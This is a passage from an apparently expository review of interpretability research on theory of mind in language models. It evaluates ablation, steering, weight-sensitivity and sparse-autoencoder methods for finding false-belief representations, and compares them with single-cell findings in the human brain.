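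Outliers can also distort the random control. If researchers ablate a random 1% of all units in a model with 32 layers, the chance of hitting a particular coordinate in at least one layer is 1 − 0.99³², or about 28%. With only three draws, as in the original localizer study, the average damage from random ablation can depend heavily on whether any draw hits a critical outlier. This may be why random ablation did so much harm in Qwen2.5-3B.

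### Ablating belief dimensions in 11 language models

*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi, Ghosh and Schrimpf, 2025) is the most thorough test of the small theory-of-mind localizer. It covers 11 language models and five vision-language models, which take pictures as well as text. The models have between 3 and 90 billion parameters. Two of the four authors also worked on the original localizer study.

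The belief localizer compared the same ten false-belief and ten false-photograph stories as before. A second localizer compared 100 hard arithmetic problems, using numbers from 100 to 200, with 100 easy ones, using numbers from 1 to 20. For each story or problem, the researchers averaged each dimension's value after each layer across the tokens. They then ranked all dimensions in the model by Welch's *t* and zeroed the top 1%, the bottom 1% or a random 1%, drawing the random set 15 times per model.

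They measured the damage to false-belief reasoning on three benchmarks. One was ToMi, from the original study. OpenToM has 686 false-belief questions about longer narratives in which the characters have personalities and intentions. FanToM has 642 questions about conversations that people join and leave, so some miss information. Only the 11 language models took these tests. The vision-language models took two tests of mathematical and visual reasoning, so their results are evidence about the arithmetic localizer but not about beliefs.

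Ablating the top units did not cause a significantly larger drop in accuracy than ablating random or bottom units on any of the benchmarks. On MATH, a set of 4,914 written mathematics problems, ablating the arithmetic localizer's bottom units caused a significantly larger drop than ablating its top units or random units. Ablating the top arithmetic units also lowered accuracy on all three belief benchmarks more than ablating the top belief units did. If the belief localizer had isolated a system for theory of mind, ablating the top belief units should have caused the larger drop.

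Jamaa and colleagues did not expect the damage from the bottom units because they considered these the least involved in the task. But they selected the lowest *t*-values, which are the most negative, so these dimensions differ between the two sets of stories as clearly as the top ones do, but in the opposite direction. The sign of a stream coordinate is also arbitrary. If we flip the sign of every coordinate and adjust the weights to match, the model gives the same answers, but the top and bottom sets swap. The bottom set is therefore a second selective set, and the random set is the real control. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* avoids this problem by taking the absolute value of each activation before ranking, although other rotations would still change its selection.

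The comparison with random units could also miss a real effect. A paired *t*-test on 11 models gives a significant result only if the average difference exceeds about 0.67 standard deviations of the per-model differences. The original study found an effect in four of ten models, and an effect confined to a minority of models could easily disappear in the average. The finding that arithmetic units do more harm to belief reasoning is harder to explain by low statistical power, which would not reverse the expected order.

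### Why the language localizer did better

The same method had seemed to work for language. One difference is that the language localizer used 240 sentences of each kind, while the belief localizer used ten stories of each kind. With $n$ stimuli of each kind, the random error in the difference between the two averages is about $\sqrt{2/n}$ standard deviations, which is 0.09 for 240 sentences and 0.45 for ten stories. A dimension with a true difference of half a standard deviation would typically have a *t* of 5.5 in the language localizer but 1.1 in the belief localizer, where many dimensions with no true difference would rank above it by chance.

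Jamaa and colleagues also think the stimuli may be part of the problem, and suggest adding stories that cover more aspects of social reasoning. One existing set, for example, has 48 stories about people in physical or emotional pain and 48 versions with the pain removed. Units that respond in several such contrasts would be better candidates. But too few stimuli cannot be the whole explanation, because the arithmetic localizer had 100 of each kind and its top units did no better against random ones.

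The larger localizers of Tsvilodub and colleagues are the best test of this explanation. Each has 100 stories per condition, and the control units are those with *t*-values nearest zero, which avoids the problem with negative values. Across 20 models and all localizers, ablating the selected units lowered accuracy on theory-of-mind tasks by 0.25 on the regression's log-odds scale. This drop was only 0.06 larger than the drop from ablating control units (95% interval 0.02 to 0.11). A model with 70% accuracy would lose about five and a half percentage points, a little over one of them due to the units' selectivity.

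Using more stories did produce an effect, but it was small and not specific to beliefs. Ablating the selected units harmed entity tracking about as much as theory of mind. An entity-tracking question might ask what is in Box F after a list of boxes and their contents. Following a false-belief story also requires remembering where things are, so the units may support this more general skill. Tsvilodub and colleagues draw a similar conclusion.

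The localizers also differ in what they contrast. The language localizer compares sentences with strings of non-words, which differ in vocabulary, grammar and meaning, and a model needs all of these for almost any written task. The theory-of-mind localizer compares false-belief stories with false-photograph stories, which are both ordinary English about a belief or photograph that is out of date. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without its language units can't understand the input for any task given in words. But people with damage confined to the brain's language areas can largely keep their arithmetic and theory of mind. The language ablation therefore shows that the units are necessary, but not that they are specialized in the way the brain's language network is.

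Hanna and colleagues doubt even the first conclusion. They argue that the localizer may have picked outlier dimensions, whose removal would ruin a model's language whether or not they had anything to do with language. But the localizer would not select a dimension for its size alone, because multiplying a coordinate by 20 multiplies both the difference and its standard error by 20 and leaves *t* unchanged. Their argument therefore holds only if the outliers respond differently to sentences and non-words.

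There is some reason to expect outlier dimensions among the selected units. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) traces outlier dimensions in the last layer to a tendency to predict frequent words, and strings of non-words contain few of those. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that outliers in other layers appear mainly on the first token and on tokens with little meaning, such as full stops. The Swiss university EPFL, where the original localizer study took place, has described fewer than 100 units as extremely relevant to language. That number is consistent with either a handful of outliers or a compact language network. Counting the outliers among the selected units, and repeating the ablation with average values instead of zeros, would help distinguish between these explanations.

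Hanna and colleagues looked for a language network in another way, by finding the circuit for each of ten tasks in five models. Five tasks were grammatical or lexical, and five required knowledge or reasoning. They left out social reasoning because models were generally poor at it. The circuits for two language tasks typically shared 15% of their combined connections, compared with 11% for a language task and a reasoning task, so there was no single set of connections for language. Yet a circuit for one language task performed other language tasks better than it performed reasoning tasks. Models may therefore be somewhat specialized for language without having a fixed set of units that a localizer could find.

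Jamaa and colleagues offer another explanation. They suggest that the outputs of whole layers may be too coarse, and they recommend recording activations inside the layers. This is consistent with the argument for studying MLP neurons. It is also consistent with the argument for studying directions, because zeroing 1% of the coordinates may remove very little of a belief direction.

### Steering along belief directions

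Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) worked with directions from the start. They gave Mistral-7B short stories, each followed by a statement of a belief. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces the oat milk with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. The statement "The milk pitcher contains oat milk" is false in both versions, but Noor believes it when she hasn't seen the swap. Each statement therefore has two labels, one for whether the protagonist (here Noor) believes it and one for whether it is true according to an oracle who knows the whole story.

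The researchers recorded the output of every attention head at the last token and trained a logistic regression on each head to predict the labels. Many heads predicted the oracle's label well. Most were no better than guessing on the protagonist's label, but a group in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy. Another classifier predicted both labels together, so it could distinguish statements that only Noor believes from statements that are true.

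They then used the classifiers' weights to steer the model. For the heads whose classifiers were most accurate, they added a vector $\alpha\sigma\theta$ to the head's output, where $\theta$ is the chosen direction, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the activations along it, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The head's output matrix carries this addition into the residual stream. If we rotate the stream, the matrix rotates with it and the intervention has exactly the same effect, whereas the effect of zeroing coordinates can change.

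The test questions asked what the protagonist believes. The combined direction in the table favours statements that the protagonist believes but the oracle knows to be false.

| Model and direction added | True-belief accuracy | False-belief accuracy | Both versions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, none | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral-7B, random | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Mistral-7B, towards protagonist | 96% | 30% | 29% |
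| Mistral-7B, away from oracle | 84% | 49% | 41% |
| Mistral-7B, combined | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-7B, none | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-7B, random | 72% | 49% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-7B, combined | 63% | 74% | 38% |

In Mistral, the combined direction doubled accuracy on false beliefs and nearly doubled the share of stories for which the model answered both versions correctly. Random directions in equally informative heads had almost no effect, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the improvement.

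DeepSeek's false-belief accuracy also rose steeply, but the share of items it got right in both versions hardly changed, while the share it got right in exactly one rose from 46% to 61%. A model that gives the same answer in both versions gets exactly one right, so steering seems to have shifted DeepSeek's preference between the answers without improving its ability to tell the two situations apart.

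The direction found on the belief questions also raised Mistral's false-belief accuracy on other tasks. It rose from 30% to 40% when the model had to predict what the protagonist would do, and from 22% to 38% when it had to infer a belief from an action. On the inference task, true-belief accuracy fell from 91% to 73%.

These experiments show that changing a belief direction can change a model's answers about belief. The ablations of single dimensions did not reliably show such an effect. The experiments don't prove that the model normally uses the direction in the same way, because steering pushes activations beyond their usual values. Researchers could test this by removing the direction or patching in its value from the matching story.

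Later work combines the two kinds of test. *CoSToM* (2026) traces which layers causally affect theory of mind, then steers only those layers, which improved social reasoning and dialogue quality. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* aims to explain how a model tracks what characters believe. Steele and colleagues' comparison with random subspaces belongs to the same line of work. None of these studies requires a single dimension to represent a belief.

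### Changing the weights

Researchers can also intervene on the weights, which determine how the model processes every text. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, looked for the weights that matter most for theory of mind. The study later appeared in *npj Artificial Intelligence* under a different title, according to Stevens Institute of Technology, where two of the researchers work.

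For each weight $w_i$, they estimated how much a small change would raise the model's error on belief stories, using the average squared gradient

$$s_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(\frac{\partial \ell_j}{\partial w_i}\right)^2,$$

where $\ell_j$ is the error on story $j$. They took the weights with the highest scores and dropped any that also scored highest on ordinary web text. They replaced each remaining weight with the average of the other weights in its matrix. Changing about 0.001% of the weights was enough to lower the average score on theory-of-mind questions in most models, while changing equally many random weights had practically no effect. In a model with eight billion parameters, 0.001% is about 80,000 weights.

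Only two of the eight types of question in the average involve false beliefs. In the other six, the person sees what happened, learns about it or has nothing to be wrong about. The table separates the two groups for five of the models, using the scores that Wu and colleagues report.

| Model | False-belief questions, before and after | True-belief questions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 57.0%, 26.0% | 63.3%, 56.7% |
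| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.8%, 18.8% | 72.9%, 51.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.3%, 53.0% | 61.7%, 50.3% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 77.8%, 80.0% | 55.2%, 42.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 14.5%, 33.8% | 46.2%, 39.6% |

False-belief reasoning declined most in the first two models but improved in the last two, where only true-belief reasoning got worse. For each model, Wu and colleagues tried 25 settings for the number of weights and reported the most damaging one, which makes the drops look larger than they would with a setting chosen in advance.

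The damage extended beyond theory of mind. Most models also did worse on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and had more trouble repeating a passage word for word. Wu and colleagues trace this to how attention uses word order. Most current models use rotary position embedding, which rotates fixed pairs of numbers inside each attention head by an angle that depends on the token's position. Many of the sensitive weights act on the pairs with the largest values. Changing these weights disturbed a common pattern in which attention heads place spare attention on the first token of the text. In one layer of Llama-3-8B, this pattern shifted noticeably in more than 30% of cases.

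Jamba, the only model without rotary embedding, improved slightly after the change, from an average of 61.8% to 63.4%. But Jamba differs from the others in many other ways, so we can't conclude from one model that the position method is responsible. The results fit a simpler explanation. Following a story about Tom and a jar requires keeping track of who did what and in what order, and the altered weights may support that ability in general.

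Changing weights can reveal things that ablating units in the stream cannot, because it alters how a block takes in information or passes it on, whereas ablation removes information at one point. Wu and colleagues could therefore find a dependence on attention and word order without first finding a unit that responds to beliefs. But individual weights, like dimensions, depend on the axes, and rotating the stream generally turns a change to a few weights into a change to many. The 0.001% figure therefore describes the model as stored and doesn't measure how compact its theory of mind is.

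### Causal evidence in the human brain

The human belief cells have not passed a causal test either. Jamali and colleagues recorded the cells in 2021 but did not silence or stimulate them, so the cells might only receive the result of belief reasoning from elsewhere in the brain.

Such a test is hard to do in people. Hanna and colleagues note that causal evidence about the human brain comes mainly from brain damage and from magnetic stimulation through the skull, both of which affect far more than one cell. Optogenetics allows finer experiments by controlling chosen neurons with light, but researchers use it only in other animals. In a language model, anyone with access to the weights can change a single number and rerun the same story.

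## Are sparse features more reliable units?

Sparse features solve the coordinate problem, because rotating the residual stream leaves an SAE's activations unchanged if its weights are rotated to match. Researchers still have to choose a few features from a very large number, and if the stories they compare differ in more than belief, they can choose the wrong features as easily as the wrong dimensions. The available features also depend on the SAE, because two SAEs for the same model can contain different ones.

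### Choosing among 65,536 features

A researcher could repeat the 2023 belief study with a dictionary of 65,536 features. If no feature were related to belief and the test's false-positive rate were exactly 5%, about 3,277 features would pass, compared with 410 of Falcon-40B's dimensions. Public collections are larger. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope (2024), for example, has over 30 million features across more than 400 SAEs for two Gemma 2 models.

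As with dimensions, testing the selected features on new stories removes most of those that passed by chance, since only 2.5% of them would pass again in the same direction.

| Units tested | Pass by chance | Pass again on a second set | Pass again on a third set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 410 | 10 | 0.3 |
| 65,536 | 3,277 | 82 | 2 |
| 30 million | 1,500,000 | 37,500 | 938 |

The real number of false positives would probably be lower, because most features are inactive on most texts. Suppose a feature is active in exactly one of the two stories in each of $m$ pairs, and in both or neither in the rest. The probability that all $m$ activations fall on the same side by chance is $2 \times 0.5^m$, which is below 0.05 only when $m$ is at least 6. A feature that separates fewer than six pairs therefore cannot pass a test of this kind.

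The same arithmetic shows an advantage of sparse features. A feature that was active in only the false-belief story in 22 of the 38 pairs, and never in only the true-belief story, would pass a Bonferroni correction for 65,536 tests. A dimension that carries a small share of a belief direction is very unlikely to give such a clear result.

New stories help only if they don't repeat the confounds of the old ones. If the false-belief versions in all three sets contain more surprises, a feature that tracks surprise can pass all three tests. One possible source of held-out material is the balanced set of 192 false-belief variants given to 17 open models in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026).

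### Features in untrained models

A model with random weights has learned nothing. If SAE features from such a model look as good as those from a trained one, then how good features look is poor evidence of what a model learned in training.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Some of their random models had Pythia's weights from before training. In others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, either including the embeddings or leaving them as trained. As a further control, they gave a trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, so repeated tokens had different inputs.

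They trained SAEs on all of these and sampled 100 features from each SAE. As in Cunningham and colleagues' study, a language model described each feature and then predicted from the description where the feature was active. In Pythia-6.9b, the prediction scores for trained and random models overlapped, while the control scored near chance. Standard reconstruction measures were also similar in many settings.

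One possible reason is that random layers preserve structure already present in the text. Suppose a token's input vector is $x = Dz$, where $z$ is a sparse list of feature strengths and the columns of $D$ are the feature directions. After multiplication by a random matrix $W$, the vector is

$$Wx = (WD)z.$$

The directions have changed, but the sparse list $z$ is the same, so an SAE can look for the same features as before. Heap and colleagues use small artificial examples to show that random nonlinear layers may preserve or even increase this sparsity, but they do not determine which effect explains their main result.

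Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that such scores did separate a trained one-layer transformer from a random one, and Heap and colleagues also found a clearer gap in their smallest models. They also measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. Features in the trained models became less tied to single tokens in later layers, while those in the random models mostly stayed tied to one token or a few. Heap and colleagues therefore don't conclude that SAEs learn nothing from trained models.

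A belief study could use this difference. A feature for the word "unaware" could appear in a random model, but a feature that depends on whether Tom saw the jar move should appear only after training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that 20 random versions of a model are enough to reach a p-value below 0.05. Doing this with SAEs takes extra compute because each random model needs its own SAE.

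### Partly random dictionaries

Researchers can also randomize the SAE instead of the model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) began with artificial data whose true features they knew. Each data point was a vector of 100 numbers that combined about 20 active features from a set of 3,200, each with a random direction. They gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and sparsity.

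When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features and the TopK design recovered 43%. Nearly all the features they found were common. A feature for other people's false beliefs is probably rare in ordinary text, so an SAE could miss it and still reconstruct the residual stream well.

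This test may be harder than the real problem. Under the earlier estimate for nearly perpendicular directions, 20 active features in 100 dimensions produce a typical interference of √20/√100, or 0.45. In Gemma-2-2B, with a width of 2,304, even 160 active features would produce only about 0.26. Good recovery is also possible in principle, since the TopK design recovered 99.9% of the artificial features when all were equally common, although another popular design recovered only three of the 3,200.

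Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs with 73,728 features each on Gemma-2-2B, and restricted the training of some of these SAEs. In one version, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value. This version scored 0.88 for interpretability, against 0.90 for an ordinary SAE, and did at least as well when the researchers used it to edit facts, such as changing the country the model associates with Paris without changing the language.

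This version is less random than it sounds. A direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting value and still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature that was perpendicular to that value, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so training can still align a direction with a feature much more closely than chance would.

The stricter versions are more informative. With fixed random decoder directions, explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and the score for editing facts fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6, so SAEs learn useful directions. But when the researchers chose the single best feature for recognizing a concept, the version with fixed decoder directions was as accurate as the ordinary SAE, at 70%. A version with random encoder directions, where training adjusted only the thresholds and the decoder, reached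 65%.

A belief study would also find its features by choosing the single best unit. Among tens of thousands of random directions, some will match a concept fairly well by luck. This makes it harder to interpret Gao and colleagues' finding that the best SAE feature recognized concepts better than the best residual-stream dimension. A fairer comparison would include as many random directions as there are features. Korznikov and colleagues regard their results as a criticism of current tests rather than a rejection of SAEs.

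### Different seeds, different features

An SAE feature may be absent when researchers retrain the SAE from different random weights, whereas a cell that responds to false beliefs exists however they analyse it.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the output of one MLP block of Pythia-160m. Each had 32,768 features, and training used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both. They then paired each feature in one SAE with exactly one in the other to maximize the average similarity. They did this separately for the encoder and decoder directions, and called a feature shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

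By this definition, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features. For SAEs with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine SAEs for the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no match in the other eight.

Shared features were easier to interpret on average, but a feature with a clear meaning in one SAE did not always have a match in the other. For example, one feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1. Its closest partner in the other SAE had an average cosine similarity of 0.10 and seemed to respond to characters inside longer words.

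Older ReLU SAE designs with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK designs, and earlier studies of smaller dictionaries for GPT-2 found that more than 90% of features were shared. Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries reduced it.

More training data may also help. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on less data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one SAE design on Gemma-2-2B, the share of features that closely matched a reference feature rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million tokens, and scores for feature descriptions did not consistently improve with more data. A researcher therefore could not tell from either measure that most of the features had no close match in the reference.

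Ghosh and colleagues also prove that two SAEs will agree if they are trained on enough data, but the proof makes the strong assumptions that there is a single best dictionary, apart from the order of its features, and that training finds it. Paulo and Belrose think training often fails to find that dictionary because the SAE's loss has many local optima, solutions that no small change can improve.

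Although individual features are unstable, the subspaces that contain them may be stable. According to Ghosh and colleagues, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features contribute little to reconstruction and lie in small subspaces that reappear across seeds. Suppose one SAE describes a plane with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another describes it with (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). The best pairing gives each direction a partner with a cosine of only 0.6, so Paulo and Belrose would not count either feature as shared, even though both SAEs found the same plane. This is the same coordinate problem in a smaller space, and the subspace is the better unit for such features.

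Newer methods are meant to make the features themselves stable. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites one of them, Archetypal SAEs, which Fel and colleagues designed to produce more stable dictionaries in large vision models. For a language model, the simplest precaution is to train several SAEs from different random seeds and keep only the belief features that recur. Gemma Scope's SAEs can't be used for this check. Its developers told Paulo and Belrose that all of these SAEs started from the same seed, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

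### Splitting and absorption

Even a stable dictionary may lack a single feature for the concept being studied. In feature splitting, several specific features in a large dictionary replace one general feature from a smaller one. A large dictionary might have one feature for moved objects, another for surprise parties and a third for successful lies, but none for false beliefs in general. In a set of 38 varied story pairs, each of these specific features might separate fewer than six pairs and fail the test.

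Absorption is harder to notice. Paulo and Belrose describe an example from Chanin and colleagues, in which an SAE has one feature for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". The general feature may then fail to activate on "lion".

The sparsity penalty encourages an SAE to merge a general feature into a more specific one. Let $g$ be the direction for words that start with L and $s$ the direction for lions, both of length 1 and perpendicular. On the word "lion", the stream contains $g + s$. If the SAE represents this with two features, one for each direction, the L1 penalty is 2λ. If it instead stores the combined direction $(g+s)/\sqrt{2}$, one feature with an activation of 1.41 gives the same vector, with a penalty of only 1.41λ. The SAE can still use $g$ for all other words that start with L.

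A general false-belief feature could similarly be inactive in stories about moved objects if a more specific feature had absorbed it there. Researchers who used such stories would find the specific feature and miss the general one. More training data doesn't reliably prevent this, since SAEs trained on less data often did better on Ghosh and colleagues' measure of absorption.

Matryoshka SAEs, one proposed remedy, contain nested dictionaries of increasing size, and even the smallest has to reconstruct the activations on its own. The small dictionaries can therefore hold general features that more specific ones can't easily replace. Matryoshka SAEs were among the three designs that recovered few features in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, but the features in that test were independent of one another, so the design had no hierarchy to exploit.

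Splitting also raises the question of how small a feature should be. Paulo and Belrose cite work in which a second SAE broke the features of the first into more specific ones. They conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

### SAE features and simple probes

If SAE features are close to the model's own concepts, they should help detect those concepts. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as deciding whether a headline appeared on a front page. It compared classifiers that used 16 or 128 SAE features with standard classifiers, or probes, that used all the dimensions of Gemma-2-9B's residual stream.

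For each task, the researchers chose the method that did best on validation data and measured its performance on separate test data. They then repeated this without the SAE classifiers. SAE classifiers did best on validation data in 14 tasks, but including them as options slightly lowered average test performance. SAE classifiers gave no advantage on average with few examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels, where the researchers had expected them to be most useful.

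An earlier study by Bricken and colleagues found a small advantage for SAEs on one dataset. It used each feature's highest activation across all the tokens in a text, and its baseline used the highest value of each coordinate of the stream. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that this is a poor baseline because the stream's coordinates are unlikely to be privileged. When they took the highest activations of SAE features in the same way and compared them with ordinary probes on the last token, SAEs did better on 19.6% of datasets. This fell to 8.7% when the comparison also included a probe that learns which tokens to weight.

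Korznikov and colleagues cite two other comparisons from 2025, a Google DeepMind report by Smith and colleagues and the steering benchmark AxBench, as further evidence that SAEs underperform in practical use. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) also cites AxBench, whose subtitle includes the claim that "even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders".

Some SAE researchers reply that these tests use SAEs for the wrong purpose. Peng, Movva and colleagues recommend using SAEs to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known ones. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov reply in the title of their paper that SAEs work well for steering "if you select the right features" (cited in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, 2026).

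A probe is the natural tool for finding a belief direction, because false belief is a known concept and researchers can write as many labelled stories as they need. Like an SAE feature, a probe keeps its output under rotation. Zhu and colleagues used probes this way, and Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024) used them in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* to study belief representations in models of different sizes.

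One advantage of SAEs over probes is that they learn their directions without labels. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences in a standard grammar dataset. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the dataset's labels. On those sentences, the feature was considerably more accurate than a probe trained on the original labels, although the two were about equally accurate overall. A probe trained on 76 belief stories will likewise learn any accidental difference between the two versions, whereas an SAE learns its directions from ordinary text. But if researchers use the same stories to choose an SAE feature, those differences can still affect the choice.

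### Labels and cue words

The label that a language model writes for an SAE feature is a guess about what the feature responds to, and it can be wrong. In Kantamneni and colleagues' study, the feature that best identified places in Italy was almost perfect at the task, but its label was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

A label can also be right but too broad. Another feature, labelled as responding to mentions of living rooms, scored 0.99 on English text, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.64 on French translations and did not activate on the French phrase for "living room".

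Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features, labels a feature from layer 1 of Gemma-2-9B, near the start of the model, "repeated mentions of the concept of belief". If the label is right, the feature should activate on mentions of belief whether or not the belief is true, and it might be inactive in the story of Tom and the jar if nobody mentions believing anything.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran the most relevant test of features chosen by a contrast. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they compared text with and without step-by-step reasoning and selected the 100 features with the largest standardized difference.

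For each feature, the researchers found the words that activated it most and inserted a few of them into text that contained no reasoning. This activated 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the combination. For each remaining feature, a language model wrote text without reasoning that activated the feature, and paraphrased the original reasoning so that the feature stopped responding. No feature passed all the tests. Steering with a few features barely changed the models' scores on reasoning tasks.

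Ma and colleagues explain why SAEs might favour cue words. Suppose reasoning text always contains a cue, such as the word "wait", with strength 1 along one direction. The reasoning itself varies from text to text. Its typical total strength is also 1, but spread evenly over $n$ other directions. If the dictionary contains exactly these directions, an L1 penalty with λ = 0.2 lowers every activation by 0.1 and sets any activation below 0.1 to zero.

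The cue keeps an activation of 0.9. With $n = 100$, a typical reasoning component is 0.1, and the SAE keeps on average about 15% of the reasoning's squared length. With $n = 900$, it keeps about 0.04%, so it records the cue and almost none of the reasoning, even though its dictionary is perfect.

Ma and colleagues applied a strict standard. They classified each feature by its strongest response to any of several ways of inserting words, and a feature that responds to "wait" could still play some part in reasoning. Researchers have not done a similar search for counterexamples with the human belief cells, but the method would be easy to apply to beliefs. They could write a true-belief story in which Ned is "unaware" of the time but sees the apple fall, and a false-belief story without any such word. A feature for false beliefs should respond only to the second story.

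Some confounds may be built into the SAE itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that learning to reconstruct activations cannot reliably separate two features that always occur together in the training data. If unseen changes and false beliefs nearly always coincide in ordinary text, one SAE feature may represent both. The photograph stories would then be needed to tell them apart.

### The search for a belief feature

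No published study appears to have used an SAE or a transcoder to isolate a feature for another person's false belief and then tested it with held-out stories, suitable controls and steering. The best causal work on belief uses directions or subspaces found with labelled examples. For instance, in *Decomposing Theory of Mind*, Chulo and Joshi (2025) raised Gemma-3-4B's accuracy on 1,000 belief questions from 32.5% to 46.7% by steering it with a single vector.

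The study by Steele and colleagues shows most clearly what an SAE study should look for. They searched for small subspaces whose contents, when swapped between two texts, change the model's answer. If one text says Anna believes the cup is blue, copying in the contents of one such subspace from a text about a red cup makes the model answer "red".

Swapping the contents of the subspace that stores the colour also changed answers about the real colour, with 89% to 95% of the effect carrying over, so this subspace is not specific to belief. A different subspace, active where the question is asked, determines whether the model reports Anna's belief or reality. Swapping that one switched the model's answer between the believed colour and the real one, without bringing in a colour from the other text. The result held in Qwen, Mistral and OLMo-2 models.

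If models process longer stories in the same way, comparing true and false beliefs may be the wrong way to find this second mechanism. Both versions of the story about Charles's wallet end by asking where Charles will look, so the model has to report his belief in both. A feature that selects belief over reality could therefore be equally active in both versions and fail the test. The features that pass might instead represent where the wallet is, or that something unexpected has happened.

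An SAE study could avoid this by asking the model two questions about each story, one about where Charles thinks the wallet is and one about where it really is. Features whose activations differ between the two questions, wherever the wallet is, would be candidates for the second mechanism. Because the questions use different words, the researchers would need to word each one in several ways and insert the cue words elsewhere, as Ma and colleagues did. They could then keep the features that recur in SAEs trained with different seeds and check whether changing them switches the model's answer on new stories. Steele and colleagues' subspaces would be a baseline. Some of these have eight dimensions, so the best match may be a group of features.

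## Which comparisons with the brain survive a change of coordinates?

A comparison between brains and language models should not depend on the arbitrary axes used to store the residual stream. Some methods give the same result under any rotation, but they also ignore which cell produced which response. This loss matters only if individual cells are meaningful units in a way that individual residual stream dimensions are not.

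### Are cells better units than dimensions?

A rotation that takes no extra energy in a transformer could take more in the brain, or be impossible there. A cell is a physical object with its own threshold and wiring, and it uses energy each time it fires. Suppose two cells replaced the two coordinates in the false-belief and apples example. In the original basis, a false belief without apples makes one cell fire at a rate of 2. After the 45-degree rotation, both cells would have to fire at 1.41, a total of 2.83. The vector has the same length, but if energy use is proportional to firing, the cells would use 41% more energy. The story with apples and a true belief would need a rate of −1.41, which no cell can produce.

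The main objection is that many cells don't respond to just one thing. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* traces the term "mixed selectivity" to a 2013 study by Rigotti and colleagues, who used it for prefrontal cells that respond to combinations of variables. The mixing is mostly nonlinear, meaning a cell's response to a combination is not the sum of its responses to the parts.

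Cells that respond to combinations of features are useful. Suppose one cell fires at a rate of 1 for stories with false beliefs, another fires at 1 for stories with apples, and both are otherwise silent. No weighted sum of their rates can separate stories with exactly one of these features from stories with both or neither. A weighted sum can do this if we add a third cell that fires at 1 only when both features are present. The belief cell's rate plus the apple cell's rate, minus twice the third cell's rate, is 1 for stories with exactly one feature and 0 for the rest.

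*Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* argues that mixed codes also make information more reliable, even when no task requires the combination. In *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2022) found that cells with this selectivity were more common in the macaque dorsolateral prefrontal cortex than in the posterior parietal cortex.

When every cell mixes variables with its own weights, the population has no clear classes of cells, so many neuroscientists treat the whole population as the unit. The human recordings fit this view better than the phrase "belief cell" suggests. Jamali and colleagues found that the belief cells overlapped with the photograph cells about as much as random mixing would produce, whereas a population specialized for beliefs should have overlapped less.

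Mixed selectivity makes a cell harder to interpret, but it doesn't make the cell an arbitrary unit. A rotated coordinate is a linear mixture that exists only in the analysis, whereas a cell's nonlinear mixture depends on its own threshold. Cells therefore form a privileged basis, though that basis need not align with simple features. Some cells do seem to have an axis of their own. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes cells in visual area V4 whose responses change gradually between the images that activate them most and least.

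### Testing for shared axes

If the axes of a brain or network were arbitrary, two systems could represent the same things through quite different units. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, developed a way to test this. Soft matching pairs units from two systems according to how similarly they respond to the same stimuli:

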